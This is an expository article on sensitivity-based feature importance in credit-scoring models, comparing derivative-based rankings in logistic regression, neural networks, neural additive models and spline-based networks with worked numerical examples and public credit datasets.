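# Sensitivity-based feature importance in additive and neural credit-scoring models

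## Credit-scoring models and what it means for an input to matter

A credit-scoring model uses what a lender knows about a borrower, such as income, card balances and past late payments, to estimate the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. Sensitivity-based feature importance ranks the model's inputs, or features. For each input, an analyst measures how fast the model's output changes when that input changes slightly, then averages the result over many borrowers. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method for neural networks and tries it on credit-card defaults. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) applies it to a more transparent kind of network that must follow rules such as "more late payments never lower the risk".

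Lenders want such rankings partly because they have to give refused applicants reasons. Validators, who check a model before and during its use, want to know whether its output depends on inputs that make business sense or on stand-ins for race or sex.

### From log-odds to neural networks

Most scoring models add up log-odds rather than probabilities, because a sum of many terms can easily fall below 0 or rise above 1. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 10% to −2.20 and 1% to −4.60. The probability for log-odds z is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a borrower's probability of default from 10% to about 23%, but from 1% to only about 2.7%. Any description of how far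 an input moves the output therefore has to include the scale.

Logistic regression, the standard tool of the trade, gives each input a fixed weight:

log-odds = b + w_1 x_1 + ... + w_p x_p

The subscript p is the number of inputs, not the probability. A one-unit rise in x_j adds w_j to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^(w_j). In one of the logistic regressions in Zhang, Ray and colleagues (2018), *A Descriptive Study of Variable Discretization and Cost-Sensitive Logistic Regression*, the weight on the number of payments 30 to 59 days late is about 0.50, so each additional such payment multiplies the odds of default by about 1.65. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) explain that the industry has stayed with logistic regression because auditors know how to read it, banks can monitor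 it input by input, and a refusal breaks down into a sum of separate effects.

Logistic regression's weakness is that its effects are straight lines, so a tenth late payment adds as much as the first. Banks usually get around this by dividing each input's range into bins and giving each bin its own value. Bücker and colleagues built a scorecard of this kind with 16 inputs, using 10,459 home-equity credit applications released by the American credit-score company FICO. A score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1, and every 20 additional points double the odds, so this kind of score is the log-odds in different units.

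A fully connected network doesn't assume that effects are straight lines or that each input acts separately. It consists of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Because every unit in the first layer combines all the inputs, the effect of a late payment can depend on income, age and every other input. The network that Horel and colleagues trained on card defaults has 23 inputs and one layer of 64 units, which gives it roughly 1,700 adjustable parameters, none of which shows the effect of an input on its own.

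The neural additive model, or NAM, sits between the two. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input a small neural network of its own and added up the results:

log-odds = b + f_1(x_1) + ... + f_p(x_p)

Each f_j is a shape function, a curve that depends on x_j alone. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is a logistic regression. Agarwal and colleagues train all the small networks together, then shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data and adjust the constant b to compensate. To score an applicant, one reads each curve at the applicant's value and adds the readings. In their FICO example, a long credit history raised one applicant's credit score, while frequent use of credit and a heavy instalment burden lowered another's. Plotting the curves shows the whole model.

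A NAM cannot represent interactions, so a late payment counts the same whatever the borrower earns. On the FICO data, where the task was to predict the credit score itself, Agarwal and colleagues measured a typical error of 4.34 points for linear regression, 3.49 for the NAM and 3.32 for an unrestricted network. Even without interactions, the NAM achieved about five-sixths of the unrestricted network's improvement over linear regression.

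Few lenders score credit with either kind of network. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports that logistic regression and its close relatives still dominate default modelling. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI of some kind. Estimates for credit scoring alone differ widely. Schwartz and colleagues cite 54% of European banks for November 2024, while supervisory data on large banks point to far fewer. Ten of the banks in the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) used AI for credit scoring, and they made up about 67% of the large banks reporting such systems in production. That implies some 15 banks out of about 110. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) adds that the workshop banks relied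 mainly on decision trees for credit and used neural networks mainly to detect fraud.

Research is more active. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) includes NAMs trained on two credit datasets, one of them FICO's, and *DTD-VAE* (2026) presents a new neural model for credit risk and tests it on several public loan datasets.

### Sensitivity, contribution and predictive value

The partial derivative of a model's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves a little and all the others stay where they are. Suppose a model has

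log-odds = −3 + 0.6d + 2u²

where d is the number of late payments and u is the share of the card limit in use. An applicant with one late payment and half the limit in use has log-odds of −1.9, a probability of default of 13%. Raise u from 0.50 to 0.51, leave d alone, and the log-odds go up by 0.0202. Divided by the step of 0.01, that is a rate of 2.02, and as the step shrinks the rate settles at exactly 2. This is the applicant's sensitivity to u. For someone who uses 90% of the limit it is 3.6, because the curve is steeper there. The sensitivity to d is 0.6 for everybody.

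People who call an input important may mean that the model has a high sensitivity to it, so the output changes when the input changes. They may also mean that the input makes a large contribution, accounting for much of a prediction or much of the difference between two borrowers' predictions. Or they may mean that the input has predictive value, so the model is worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones without it.

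A model with two inputs is enough to pull these apart. Let

log-odds = −3 + 2r + 0.5a

where r is 1 if the applicant has been bankrupt and 0 otherwise, and a is the number of card accounts. One applicant in 100 has been bankrupt, the number of accounts is spread evenly from 0 to 6, and the two are unrelated. The usual yardstick for predictive value is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve: the chance that the model rates a randomly picked defaulter as riskier than a randomly picked non-defaulter, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 50%. If borrowers really do default at the rates the formula gives, the full model has an AUC of 75.1%, and the inputs compare as follows.

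| | Past bankruptcy | Number of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (log-odds per unit) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Share of the variance in log-odds | 4% | 96% |
| AUC lost without the input | 0.5 points | 24.0 points |

Bankruptcy has four times the sensitivity but almost none of the contribution, since 99 applicants in 100 have the same value. Contribution and predictive value agree in this table only because the formula correctly describes the borrowers. Suppose the link between accounts and default appeared only by chance in the training sample. The first two rows would stay the same, because they depend on the model and its inputs, not on who defaulted. But a lender who dropped the number of accounts would lose no accuracy on new borrowers, and would even gain a little.

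The three ideas also require different data. An analyst can compute a sensitivity from the model and one applicant's inputs. Computing a contribution also requires a point of comparison, either a baseline applicant or the spread of inputs across a population. Measuring predictive value requires a record of who repaid.

Predictive value can itself be measured in several ways. An analyst can retrain the model without an input, though related inputs may then compensate for its absence. The analyst can also keep the model, shuffle one input's values among the applicants and record how far performance falls, as Bücker and colleagues describe. Schwartz and colleagues list three other measures built into XGBoost, a popular decision-tree program: how much an input's splits improve the fit, how many training cases those splits affect, and how often the input appears. None of these three shows whether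 a higher value of the input makes default more or less likely.

### One applicant or the whole portfolio

Importance is global when it describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset and local when it describes the model's behaviour for a single applicant. Horel and colleagues compute both from the same derivatives, called sensitivities. For global importance, they average an input's squared sensitivities over the training data, and for local importance, they use the squared sensitivity at one borrower. Bücker and colleagues match the two levels to different users, with the global view used to check a model for systematic bias and the local view used to explain the decision on a particular application.

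The bankruptcy example shows how much an input's importance can differ between levels. The baseline is the average applicant, who has three accounts. For someone with a past bankruptcy and two accounts, the bankruptcy contributes +1.98 to the log-odds and the accounts contribute −0.5. Bankruptcy therefore explains most of this person's score, although it explains only 4% of the variation across the portfolio. For someone with no bankruptcy and six accounts, the contributions are −0.02 and +1.5. Because the model is linear, the sensitivities are 2 and 0.5 for both people. Local sensitivity and local contribution can therefore rank the inputs differently for the same applicant.

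### The Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit data

Much of the evidence on how these measures behave in credit scoring comes from two public datasets. The first is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), which covers 30,000 card holders in Taiwan. The data archive OpenML lists 6,636 defaults among them, or 22.12%. The 23 inputs are the credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age, six monthly repayment statuses from April to September 2005, six monthly bills and six monthly payments. The most recent repayment status, for September, is labeled PAY_0.

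Repayment status is coded as −1 for a bill paid on time, 1 for a delay of one month, 2 for two months, and so on up to 9 for nine months or more. Chen and Ye list two further codes, −2 for a card with no spending and 0 for revolving credit, and say they are unsure how −2, −1 and 0 should rank in risk. Although the input is numeric, only the values from 1 to 9 clearly measure lateness.

The Give Me Some Credit dataset comes from a 2011 Kaggle competition and describes 150,000 borrowers, 6.68% of whom fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. Zhang and colleagues found that income or the number of dependents was missing for 29,731 borrowers. Removing them leaves 120,269, of whom 6.95% defaulted. Chen and Ye give this total as 120,969, apparently by mistake, since their 8,357 defaults are 6.95% of 120,269. Three of the ten inputs count how many times the borrower was 30 to 59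 days, 60 to 89 days, and 90 or more days past due. The others are age, monthly income, the ratio of debt payments to income, the number of dependents, the number of open loans and credit lines, the number of real-estate loans, and utilisation (card and credit-line balances divided by credit limits).

Utilisation should mostly lie between 0 and 1, but among the 1% of borrowers with the highest values it averages 574 and reaches 50,708. On its own, it also separates defaulters from the rest better than any other input. Zhang and colleagues measured this separation with the information value, which compares how defaulters and non-defaulters are distributed across an input's bins. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.3 is strong. Utilisation scored 1.16, the 30-to-59-day and 90-day counts about 0.48 each, and the number of dependents 0.03.

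Chen and Ye trained the main model types on both datasets. On the Taiwan data, logistic regression reached an AUC of 73.6%, and the fully connected network and the NAM both reached 78.9%. On Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression reached 77.9% and both networks reached 80.0%. When they retrained the fully connected network on the Taiwan data without sex, education, marital status and age, its AUC went from 78.6% to 78.9%. Dropping age from the Give Me Some Credit inputs lowered the network's AUC from 81.1% to 80.0%. They left these inputs out of their final models for both datasets to avoid discrimination.

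Data preparation can matter more than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression had an AUC of 68% on five raw inputs from Give Me Some Credit, and 83% when the same inputs were binned. The second figure is higher than Chen and Ye's networks achieved, although the comparison is loose because the samples differ. Chen and Ye capped the past-due counts at eight, while *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023), a later study of monotonic models, uses a cap of four. A cap changes the range over which an analyst averages a sensitivity, so rankings from the two studies are not strictly comparable even where the inputs have the same names.

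## How the sensitivity measure is computed

To rank a trained model's inputs by sensitivity, an analyst computes the derivative of the output with respect to each input for every applicant in a dataset. For each input, the analyst squares the derivatives, averages the squares across applicants and takes the square root. The analyst then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 across all inputs. Horel and colleagues acknowledge that the idea behind this method predates their 2018 paper.

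### Slopes from backpropagation

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the error on the training data and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to find how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. To compute sensitivities, an analyst starts the same pass from the model's output instead of the error and continues it back to the inputs. Standard training software already does this, so *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) describes the derivatives as "basically a byproduct" of fitting the network.

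A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work by hand. Let d and u again be the number of late payments and the share of the card limit in use:

h_1 = tanh(0.5d + u − 1)

h_2 = tanh(−0.2d + 1.4u)

log-odds = −2 + 1.5h_1 + h_2

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, with slope 1 − tanh². For an applicant with one late payment and half the limit in use, the sums inside the brackets are 0 and 0.5, where tanh has slopes of 1 and 0.786. Each route from u to the output contributes the product of the weights along it and the slope of the unit it passes through. The route through h_1 contributes 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and the route through h_2 contributes 1.4 × 0.786 × 1 = 1.10, so the sensitivity to u is 2.60. For d, the two routes contribute 0.75 and −0.16, so the sensitivity is 0.59. In a deeper network, each product has more factors. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso,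 Portela and Muñoz, 2020) presents the whole calculation as a chain of matrices, alternating weights with activation slopes.

The analyst must also choose which output to differentiate. If z is the log-odds and p the probability of default, the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of z. An applicant with a 13% probability of default and a log-odds slope of 2 has a probability slope of about 0.23. Using the probability scale therefore gives much more weight to applicants near 50% than to applicants near 1%.

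Horel and colleagues' credit network has two outputs, the probability of default and the probability of repayment. Because these sum to 1, their slopes are equal and opposite, so the squared measure is the same for both. NeuralSens can also average the signed slopes over all of a model's outputs, but for a two-output model like this, that average is zero for every input.

The method requires a model whose slopes show how the output responds to each input. It works for neural networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a kink at 0, but its input is rarely exactly 0 for any applicant, and software assigns a slope there by convention. The method is less suited to decision trees because a tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundaries. Its derivative is therefore 0 for practically every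 applicant, even with respect to the most important input.

### Averaging over applicants

Horel and colleagues define the global importance of input j as

λ_j = (100 / C) × √[ (1/n) × Σ_i (∂f(x^i)/∂x_j)² ]

where f is the model's output, x^i is the list of inputs for applicant i, n is the number of applicants, and C is the sum of the square roots over all the inputs. Dividing by C makes the shares easy to read but discards the overall steepness of the model. If every slope were ten times larger, the shares would be the same. A share of 40 means 40% of the summed typical slopes, which is different from 40% of the variance in scores or 40% of the model's accuracy.

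Horel and colleagues average over the training data because they want to know what the network learned from it. Horel and Giesecke let the analyst choose how to weight applicants. The analyst can weight them as they occur in the population, weight every possible combination of inputs equally, or weight combinations equally within a chosen region only.

The same model can give considerably different importances depending on the data used to average the slopes. In the earlier model, with log-odds −3 + 0.6d + 2u², the slope for u is 4u. If u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its root mean square slope is 2.31, and it gets 79% of the importance against 21% for late payments. If half the borrowers use 10% of their limit and the other half use 30%, the root mean square slope is 0.89, and u gets 60% against 40% for late payments.

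Horel and colleagues also adapt the formula to recurrent networks, which read a sequence, such as six months of repayment statuses, one step at a time. When the network gives one output per sequence, they measure an input's importance from the slope for its latest value only. They rank the time lags with a separate measure. For each lag, they take the root mean square slope of every input, average over the inputs and rescale to 100. An analyst needs both measures because the first would rank an input too low if its older values matter more than its latest one.

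### A simulation with known slopes

To check that the measure gives sensible answers, Horel and colleagues generated 10,000 observations from a formula they had chosen themselves:

Y = cos X1 + sin X2 + 2 X3 + X4 + X5/100 + noise

The five inputs are independent standard normal variables. The researchers trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units on 85% of the data, and its mean squared error on the rest was 0.0127. They then computed the global importances on the training data.

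The correct shares follow from the slopes, which are −sin X1, cos X2, 2, 1 and 0.01. For a standard normal input, sin² averages (1 − e^(−2))/2, or 0.432, and cos² averages (1 + e^(−2))/2, or 0.568. The root mean square slopes are therefore 0.66, 0.75, 2, 1 and 0.01, which give shares of 14.9, 17.0, 45.2, 22.6 and 0.2 percent.

The fitted network gave the expected importances. X3 was twice as important as X4, the cosine and sine terms were roughly equal, and X5 had almost no importance. The slope of X5 is 0.01, which gives it a share of 0.2 even in data without noise, so noise isn't needed to explain the result. Horel and colleagues instead consider it natural because the effect of X5 is about as small as the noise.

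This is an easy test, with independent inputs on one common scale and no interactions. Horel and Giesecke used a harder formula, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1:

Y = 8 + X1² + X2 X3 + cos X4 + exp(X5 X6) + 0.1 X7 + noise

An eighth input, X8, has no effect. The network had 25 hidden units and was trained on 100,000 observations. The reported values are mean squared slopes, without the root taken. The value for X1 was 1.31, compared with an exact value of 1.33. The value for X7 was 0.0101, close to the square of its coefficient, and the value for X8 was about 0.000004. The measure recovered the slopes well here too, even for inputs that act only through their products with others.

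### Squares, roots, absolute values and maxima

Horel and Giesecke give three reasons for squaring the slopes. Positive and negative values no longer cancel, large slopes stand out more from small ones, and the square is smooth at zero, where the absolute value has a kink. These reasons don't rule out the alternatives, which give different numbers. The table shows the exact shares for the 2018 formula under five ways of summarizing the same slopes.

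| Term | Root mean square | Mean square | Mean absolute value | Size of signed mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos X1 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| sin X2 | 17.0 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 2 X3 | 45.2 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 39.9 |
| X4 | 22.6 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 27.7 | 20.0 |
| X5/100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Of the five measures, only the signed mean can show whether the output tends to rise or fall with the input. But it misses X1 completely, because the cosine rises on one side of zero and falls equally on the other. Squaring detects X1 but loses the direction, so a validator can't tell from a high importance for income whether the model counts higher income for or against an applicant.

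NeuralSens reports three numbers for each input: the mean slope, the standard deviation of the slopes and their root mean square. The squared root mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. Pizarroso and colleagues demonstrate these measures on data from Y = X1² − 0.5 X2 plus noise, with a third input, X3, that has no effect on Y. X1 has a mean slope near 0 and a standard deviation near 2. X2 has a mean slope near −0.5 and a standard deviation near 0. For X3, both are near 0.

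When a feature's slopes have a nonzero mean and almost no spread across cases, its effect is read as linear. A large spread can come from a curve, an interaction or both, so reading it only as a nonlinear effect is too narrow. For example, if the output is X1 times X2, the slope for X1 is X2, which varies from case to case although the effect of X1 is a straight line in every case.

Taking the square root changes each input's share of the importance but not the order of the inputs. Slopes of 2 and 1 give shares of 67% and 33% with the root, and 80% and 20% without it. This can change which inputs are selected by a cumulative cut-off, such as when Horel and colleagues keep the inputs that make up 90% of the importance. In the 2018 formula, the top three inputs have 84.9% of the importance with the root, so a 90% rule keeps a fourth, X1. Without the root, the top three have 92.8%, and the rule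 drops X1. A model without X1 would have a mean squared error of at least 0.20, about 16 times that of the fitted network.

The mean absolute value gives less weight to extreme slopes. Linja, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2023) call it mean absolute sensitivity in *Knowledge Discovery from Atomic Structures using Feature Importances* and trace it to earlier work on neural networks. They use it to find which features of a molecule determine its energy, and note that it works for any differentiable model.

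Suppose input A has a slope of 0.1 for 99 applicants in 100 and a slope of 10 for the other one, while input B has a slope of 0.5 for everybody. The mean absolute slope is 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B, so B ranks first. The root mean square slope is 1.00 for A and 0.50 for B, so A ranks first by that measure. Which ranking is better depends on whether the analyst cares about the typical applicant or about cases where a small change in the data could overturn a decision.

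The maximum depends only on an input's steepest slope. It would catch the steep region for A even if only one applicant in 10,000 were in it, but one mistyped record could also put an input at the top of the ranking. The maximum can also hide real differences between inputs whose steepest slopes are equal, as in the table, where it gives X1, X2 and X4 the same score. An analyst who has kept the whole table of slopes doesn't have to rely on one summary. *NeuralSens* plots the distribution for each input, and *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) develops "α-curves", which show how an input's sensitivities are distributed.

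### The measure for one applicant

For a single applicant there is nothing to average. Horel and colleagues justify using the slopes with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates any smooth function near a point by a straight-line formula:

f(x) − f(x^0) ≈ Σ_j ∂f(x^0)/∂x_j × (x_j − x^0_j)

Here x^0 is the applicant and x is a similar applicant. In the model with log-odds −3 + 0.6d + 2u², an applicant using half the limit (u = 0.5) has a slope of 2 for u. The expansion predicts that raising u to 0.6 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while the actual increase is 0.22. For a rise to 0.9, it predicts 0.80, while the actual increase is 1.12. The slopes describe the model's behavior near the applicant and become less accurate farther away.

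Horel and colleagues then define the local importance of input j as

λ_j^0 = (100 / C) × (∂f(x^0)/∂x_j)²

with C again chosen to make the total 100. There is no square root this time, so applying the global formula to a dataset of one applicant gives a different answer from the local formula. For the applicant above, with slopes of 0.6 for late payments and 2 for utilisation, the local formula gives 8 and 92, while the global one would give 23 and 77.

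The second pair fits the Taylor expansion better. If both inputs rise by the same small amount, the predicted changes in the log-odds are in the ratio 0.6 to 2, or 23 to 77. The expansion does not require squaring the derivatives. *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk* (Chen, Ye and Ye, 2022) uses the same global formula but keeps the plain signed derivative for individual applicants. The signed derivative seems the better choice, at least for borrowers, who need to know whether to raise or lower an input.

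### Counts and categories

A derivative describes an infinitely small change, but a count, such as the number of late payments, changes only in whole numbers. The derivative approximates the effect of one more late payment well only if the model's curve is fairly straight between one whole number and the next.

Suppose a model adds 2/(1 + e^(−10(m − 1.5))) to the log-odds for a payment that is m months late. The curve climbs steeply between one month and two but is nearly flat at both points, with a slope of 0.13. Going from one month to two adds 1.97 to the log-odds, but an analyst who looked only at the slopes at real applicants' values would conclude that the delay hardly matters.

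For categorical inputs, Chen and colleagues replace the local derivative with the effect of moving to the nearest value:

f(x_1, ..., x_j ± 1, ..., x_p) − f(x_1, ..., x_j, ..., x_p)

This one-step difference would give 1.97 in the example, and it works equally well for counts. On the Taiwan data, Chen and colleagues took card holders whose latest repayment status was a two-month delay, changed the code to one month, and found that the output changed by 64.5 percentage points on average. It's not entirely clear which output this is. Their study has one network that estimates default and another that flags the card holders on whom the first network and a logistic regression disagree. A change this large seems more plausible for the second network.

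They apply the one-step difference only to individual explanations. Their global ranking still uses derivatives for every input because, they argue, a network treats a coded category as continuous. Horel and colleagues make the same argument. This argument establishes that the derivative exists, but not that it corresponds to a change any applicant could undergo. An analyst could instead square and average the one-step differences, as is done with the derivatives. At the ends of the range, only the inward step is available, because an outward step would measure how the model extrapolates.

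Categories with no natural order pose a further difficulty. In the Taiwan data, marital status is coded 1 for married, 2 for single and 3 for divorced, so the meaning of a one-unit step depends on an arbitrary numbering. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, containing 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. But a derivative with respect to one column holds the others fixed, whereas an applicant who enters one category must leave another.

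The model's predictions don't even determine the slopes of such columns. Suppose a scoring model has a constant of −3 and adds 0 for owners, 0.5 for tenants and 0.2 for everyone else. Another model has a constant of −4 and adds 1, 1.5 and 1.2 for the same groups. Both models give every applicant the same score, because each applicant belongs to exactly one group. Yet the three slopes add up to 0.7 in the first model and 3.7 in the second.

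This is a problem for adding up the columns' scores to get one figure for the categorical feature, as Akazan and Mbingui (2025) recommend in *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. It does not affect the difference between two categories. Moving an applicant from owner to tenant, by switching off one column and switching on the other, adds 0.5 in both models.

### Earlier neural-network methods

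Researchers were using derivatives to choose a network's inputs by the early 1990s. In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000) compared sixteen ways of ranking inputs from a trained network, including five derivative-based methods published between 1993 and 1996. They tested all sixteen on seven classification problems, one of them credit approval. They scaled every input from 0 to 1, because an input's range affects its weights and therefore its importance, and averaged the results over ten networks with different starting weights.

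In the overall ranking for ordinary training, the five sensitivity methods were in the middle, from a tie for fifth to a tie for tenth. The best and worst methods both held an input at a fixed value and measured how much performance fell, which suggests that the details of a method can matter as much as its underlying principle.

Most of this work aimed to prune inputs, but some researchers wanted to learn about the subject itself. Pizarroso and colleagues cite a 1999 study that used derivatives to relate the lead content of grasses in Athens to features of the city. They also credit White and Racine (2001) with showing that the mean squared slope is a valid indicator of whether an input is irrelevant. Horel and colleagues later rescaled the square root of this quantity to 100. White and Racine estimated how much their statistics would vary by chance with the bootstrap, which repeats the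 analysis on resampled data. Horel and Giesecke set out to avoid this repeated computation for neural networks.

### Software, cost and stability

Horel and colleagues released their method as an open-source Python package. *NeuralSens* does the same job in R and accepts networks built with several common R packages. For any other fully connected network, the user can supply the weights, layer sizes and activation functions. An analyst may not need a dedicated package, since Horel and Giesecke used the gradient function built into TensorFlow, a general library for training networks.

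One forward and one backward pass through the network give an applicant's slopes for every input at once. For a model with 23 inputs, estimating the slopes by changing each input slightly would take 24 forward passes per applicant, one for the original values and one for each change. Removing inputs one at a time and retraining would mean training 23 new networks. Because the method needs only two passes per applicant, the whole calculation took Horel and colleagues half a second on 25,000 card holders.

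Computation time still grows with the size of the data and the network. Pizarroso and colleagues timed several methods on up to 10,000 observations, 90 inputs and 100 hidden units. The fastest were two older methods that only add up weights, without using the data. *NeuralSens* took about as long as a method that tracks how the output changes along each input for a few typical cases. The slowest method drew a separate response curve for every observation and every input.

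Pizarroso and colleagues tested whether networks trained on the same data give the same sensitivities. They trained 50 networks at each of three sizes (1, 10 and 20 hidden units) on their simulated data, starting from random weights. The sensitivities hardly varied once the network was large enough to predict well. The researchers conclude that an accurate network gives the same derivatives whatever its structure or training.

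Two models can make nearly the same predictions but have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a model changes its predictions by at most 0.01 but its slopes by up to 10. Real networks are usually much smoother than this, and the simulation had plenty of data and independent inputs. A lender with a smaller or messier dataset would do well to train several networks and average their importances, as Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa did.

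### Networks built from splines

Akazan and Mbingui extend the measure to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs). Each connection in a KAN passes its value through a learned curve, rather than multiplying it by a fixed weight as in an ordinary network. The curves here are splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. The first layer resembles a neural additive model because each of its curves depends on one input, but later layers apply curves to sums of the previous layer's outputs, which allows inputs to interact.

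As before, the analyst applies the chain rule by multiplying the slopes of the inner and outer curves along each route from an input to the output, then adding the products. This takes little computation because a cubic spline is a weighted sum of small bumps, at most four of which are active at any point. The resulting measure, KAN-SI, averages the absolute slopes over held-out data and multiplies the result by the input's standard deviation or interquartile range, so that the input's units cancel out.

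Akazan and Mbingui tested KAN-SI for choosing other models' inputs on eight datasets, none of which covered credit scoring. On California house prices, XGBoost explained 84.3% of the variance with all the inputs and 84.1% with the 60% that KAN-SI ranked highest. On a small, noisy diabetes dataset, selecting inputs with KAN-SI lowered the variance explained by a similar model from 42.1% to 40.2%.

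For two of the datasets, they also report how much the top 40% of inputs changed when selected from five overlapping parts of the data. On the diamond data, KAN-SI chose the same inputs every time. On images of handwritten digits, the average overlap between two of its selections was 0.72, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.86 for lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and 0.45 for a random forest.

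The inputs chosen with the sensitivity measure for the diamonds had an average correlation with one another of 0.33, compared with 0.27 for the full set. This is unsurprising because the measure scores each input by its own slope and has no penalty for choosing two inputs that carry nearly the same information.

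## What the measure becomes in an additive model

In a fully connected network, the slope for one input can depend on the values of all the others. In an additive model, the log-odds z are a constant b plus one curve for each input, and x_j appears only in its own curve, f_j. If x_j changes slightly while the other inputs stay where they are, none of the other terms changes, so

∂z/∂x_j = f_j'(x_j)

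where f_j' is the slope of the curve f_j. An applicant's sensitivity to an input therefore depends only on the applicant's value for that input. Two people who use half their card limit have the same sensitivity to utilisation, even if one has never paid late and the other has done so ten times.

In an additive model, the sensitivity to an input is the steepness of that input's curve at the applicant's value, so it is easy to read off a plot. To judge the input's importance, a reader also needs to know where applicants fall along the curve, because a steep stretch with almost no applicants adds little to the importance unless it is very steep. Agarwal and colleagues show both on one graph, with darker shading behind the curve where there is more data.

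In logistic regression each curve is a straight line with slope w_j, and the importance becomes

λ_j = 100 × |w_j| / (|w_1| + ... + |w_p|)

When Horel and colleagues compared their network with a logistic regression, they ranked the regression's inputs by the size of their weights, so they in effect applied the same measure to both models. *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024) describes the same use of weights and adds that the inputs must be suitably standardised (put on a common scale).

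### Log-odds or probability

On the probability scale, the slope is p(1 − p) times f_j'(x_j), so it depends on every input through p. In the earlier model, with log-odds −3 + 0.6d + 2u², two applicants who both use half their limit have the same log-odds slope for u, which is 2. If one has one late payment, that applicant's probability slope is 0.23, as before. If the other has five, that applicant's probability of default is 62% and the probability slope is 0.47. You can't calculate either probability slope from a plot of the utilisation curve alone.

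In logistic regression, the importances are the same on the log-odds and probability scales. Moving to the probability scale multiplies every weight by p(1 − p), which is the same for all inputs for a given applicant. The root mean square for each input is therefore |w_j| times a shared number, which cancels when the analyst rescales to 100.

The factor p(1 − p) doesn't cancel when the shape functions are curved, because one curve may be steep among safe applicants and another among risky ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are safe, with a 2% probability of default, and the other 100 are risky, with a 50% probability. The curve for input A climbs at low values and then levels off, so it has slope 1 for the safe group and slope 0 for the risky group. The curve for input B is flat at low values and then climbs, so it has slope 0 for the safe group and slope 1 for the risky group. The factor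 is 0.0196 for the safe group and 0.25 for the risky group.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square slope, log-odds | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| Importance, log-odds | 75% | 25% |
| Root mean square slope, probability | 0.019 | 0.079 |
| Importance, probability | 19% | 81% |

The model and the applicants are the same in all four rows, but the ranking reverses.

On the probability scale, the ranking also depends on the constant b. Suppose the lender moves into a safer market and recalibrates the model by subtracting 2 from everyone's log-odds. The curves and the log-odds ranking don't change, but A's share on the probability scale falls from 19% to 7%.

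Both scales are valid. Probabilities relate more directly to money, since a lender's expected loss on a loan is proportional to the probability of default. But log-odds seem better for checking what an additive model has learned, because the analyst can then judge each curve separately.

It is often unclear which scale a published ranking uses. In their paper on monotonic neural additive models, Chen and Ye define f as the probability of default and use the same f in the importance formula, which puts their ranking on the probability scale. The curves they plot beside it are the separate terms of the sum, without the constant, so a reader can't reproduce the ranking from the plots. The paper also gives the link between the sum and the probability as p/(1 − p), which is the odds without the logarithm. This must be a slip, since the sum can be negative and odds cannot. Their later paper, *How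 to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (2023), uses f for the log-odds instead. Horel and colleagues' credit network ends in a step that converts two scores into two probabilities, and they don't specify whether they took the slopes before or after that step.

### The slope of a curve and its height

Users of additive models more often rank inputs by the height of their curves. The usual measure is the mean absolute contribution:

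I_j = (1/n) × Σ_i |f_j(x_j^i)|

Here each f_j is the centred curve, whose average over the training data is zero. *InterpretML*, a software package for additive models built from decision trees, ranks terms this way. Its *Group Importances* guide gives the unit for classification as logits, another name for log-odds. In *dnamite*, a Python package for neural additive models, Van Ness and Udell (2025) call the same average a natural importance score. Agarwal and colleagues name the most important inputs in some of their models but give no formula for importance.

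The two measures can disagree completely. Let x_1 and x_2 be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with

f_1 = x_1 − 0.5

f_2 = 0.1 × sin(20π x_2)

The first curve is a straight line from −0.5 to 0.5, while the second is a ripple that stays within 0.1 of zero. The mean absolute contributions are 0.25 and 0.064, so x_1 accounts for 80% of their total. The root mean square slopes are 1 and 4.44, so x_2 accounts for 82% of the total sensitivity.

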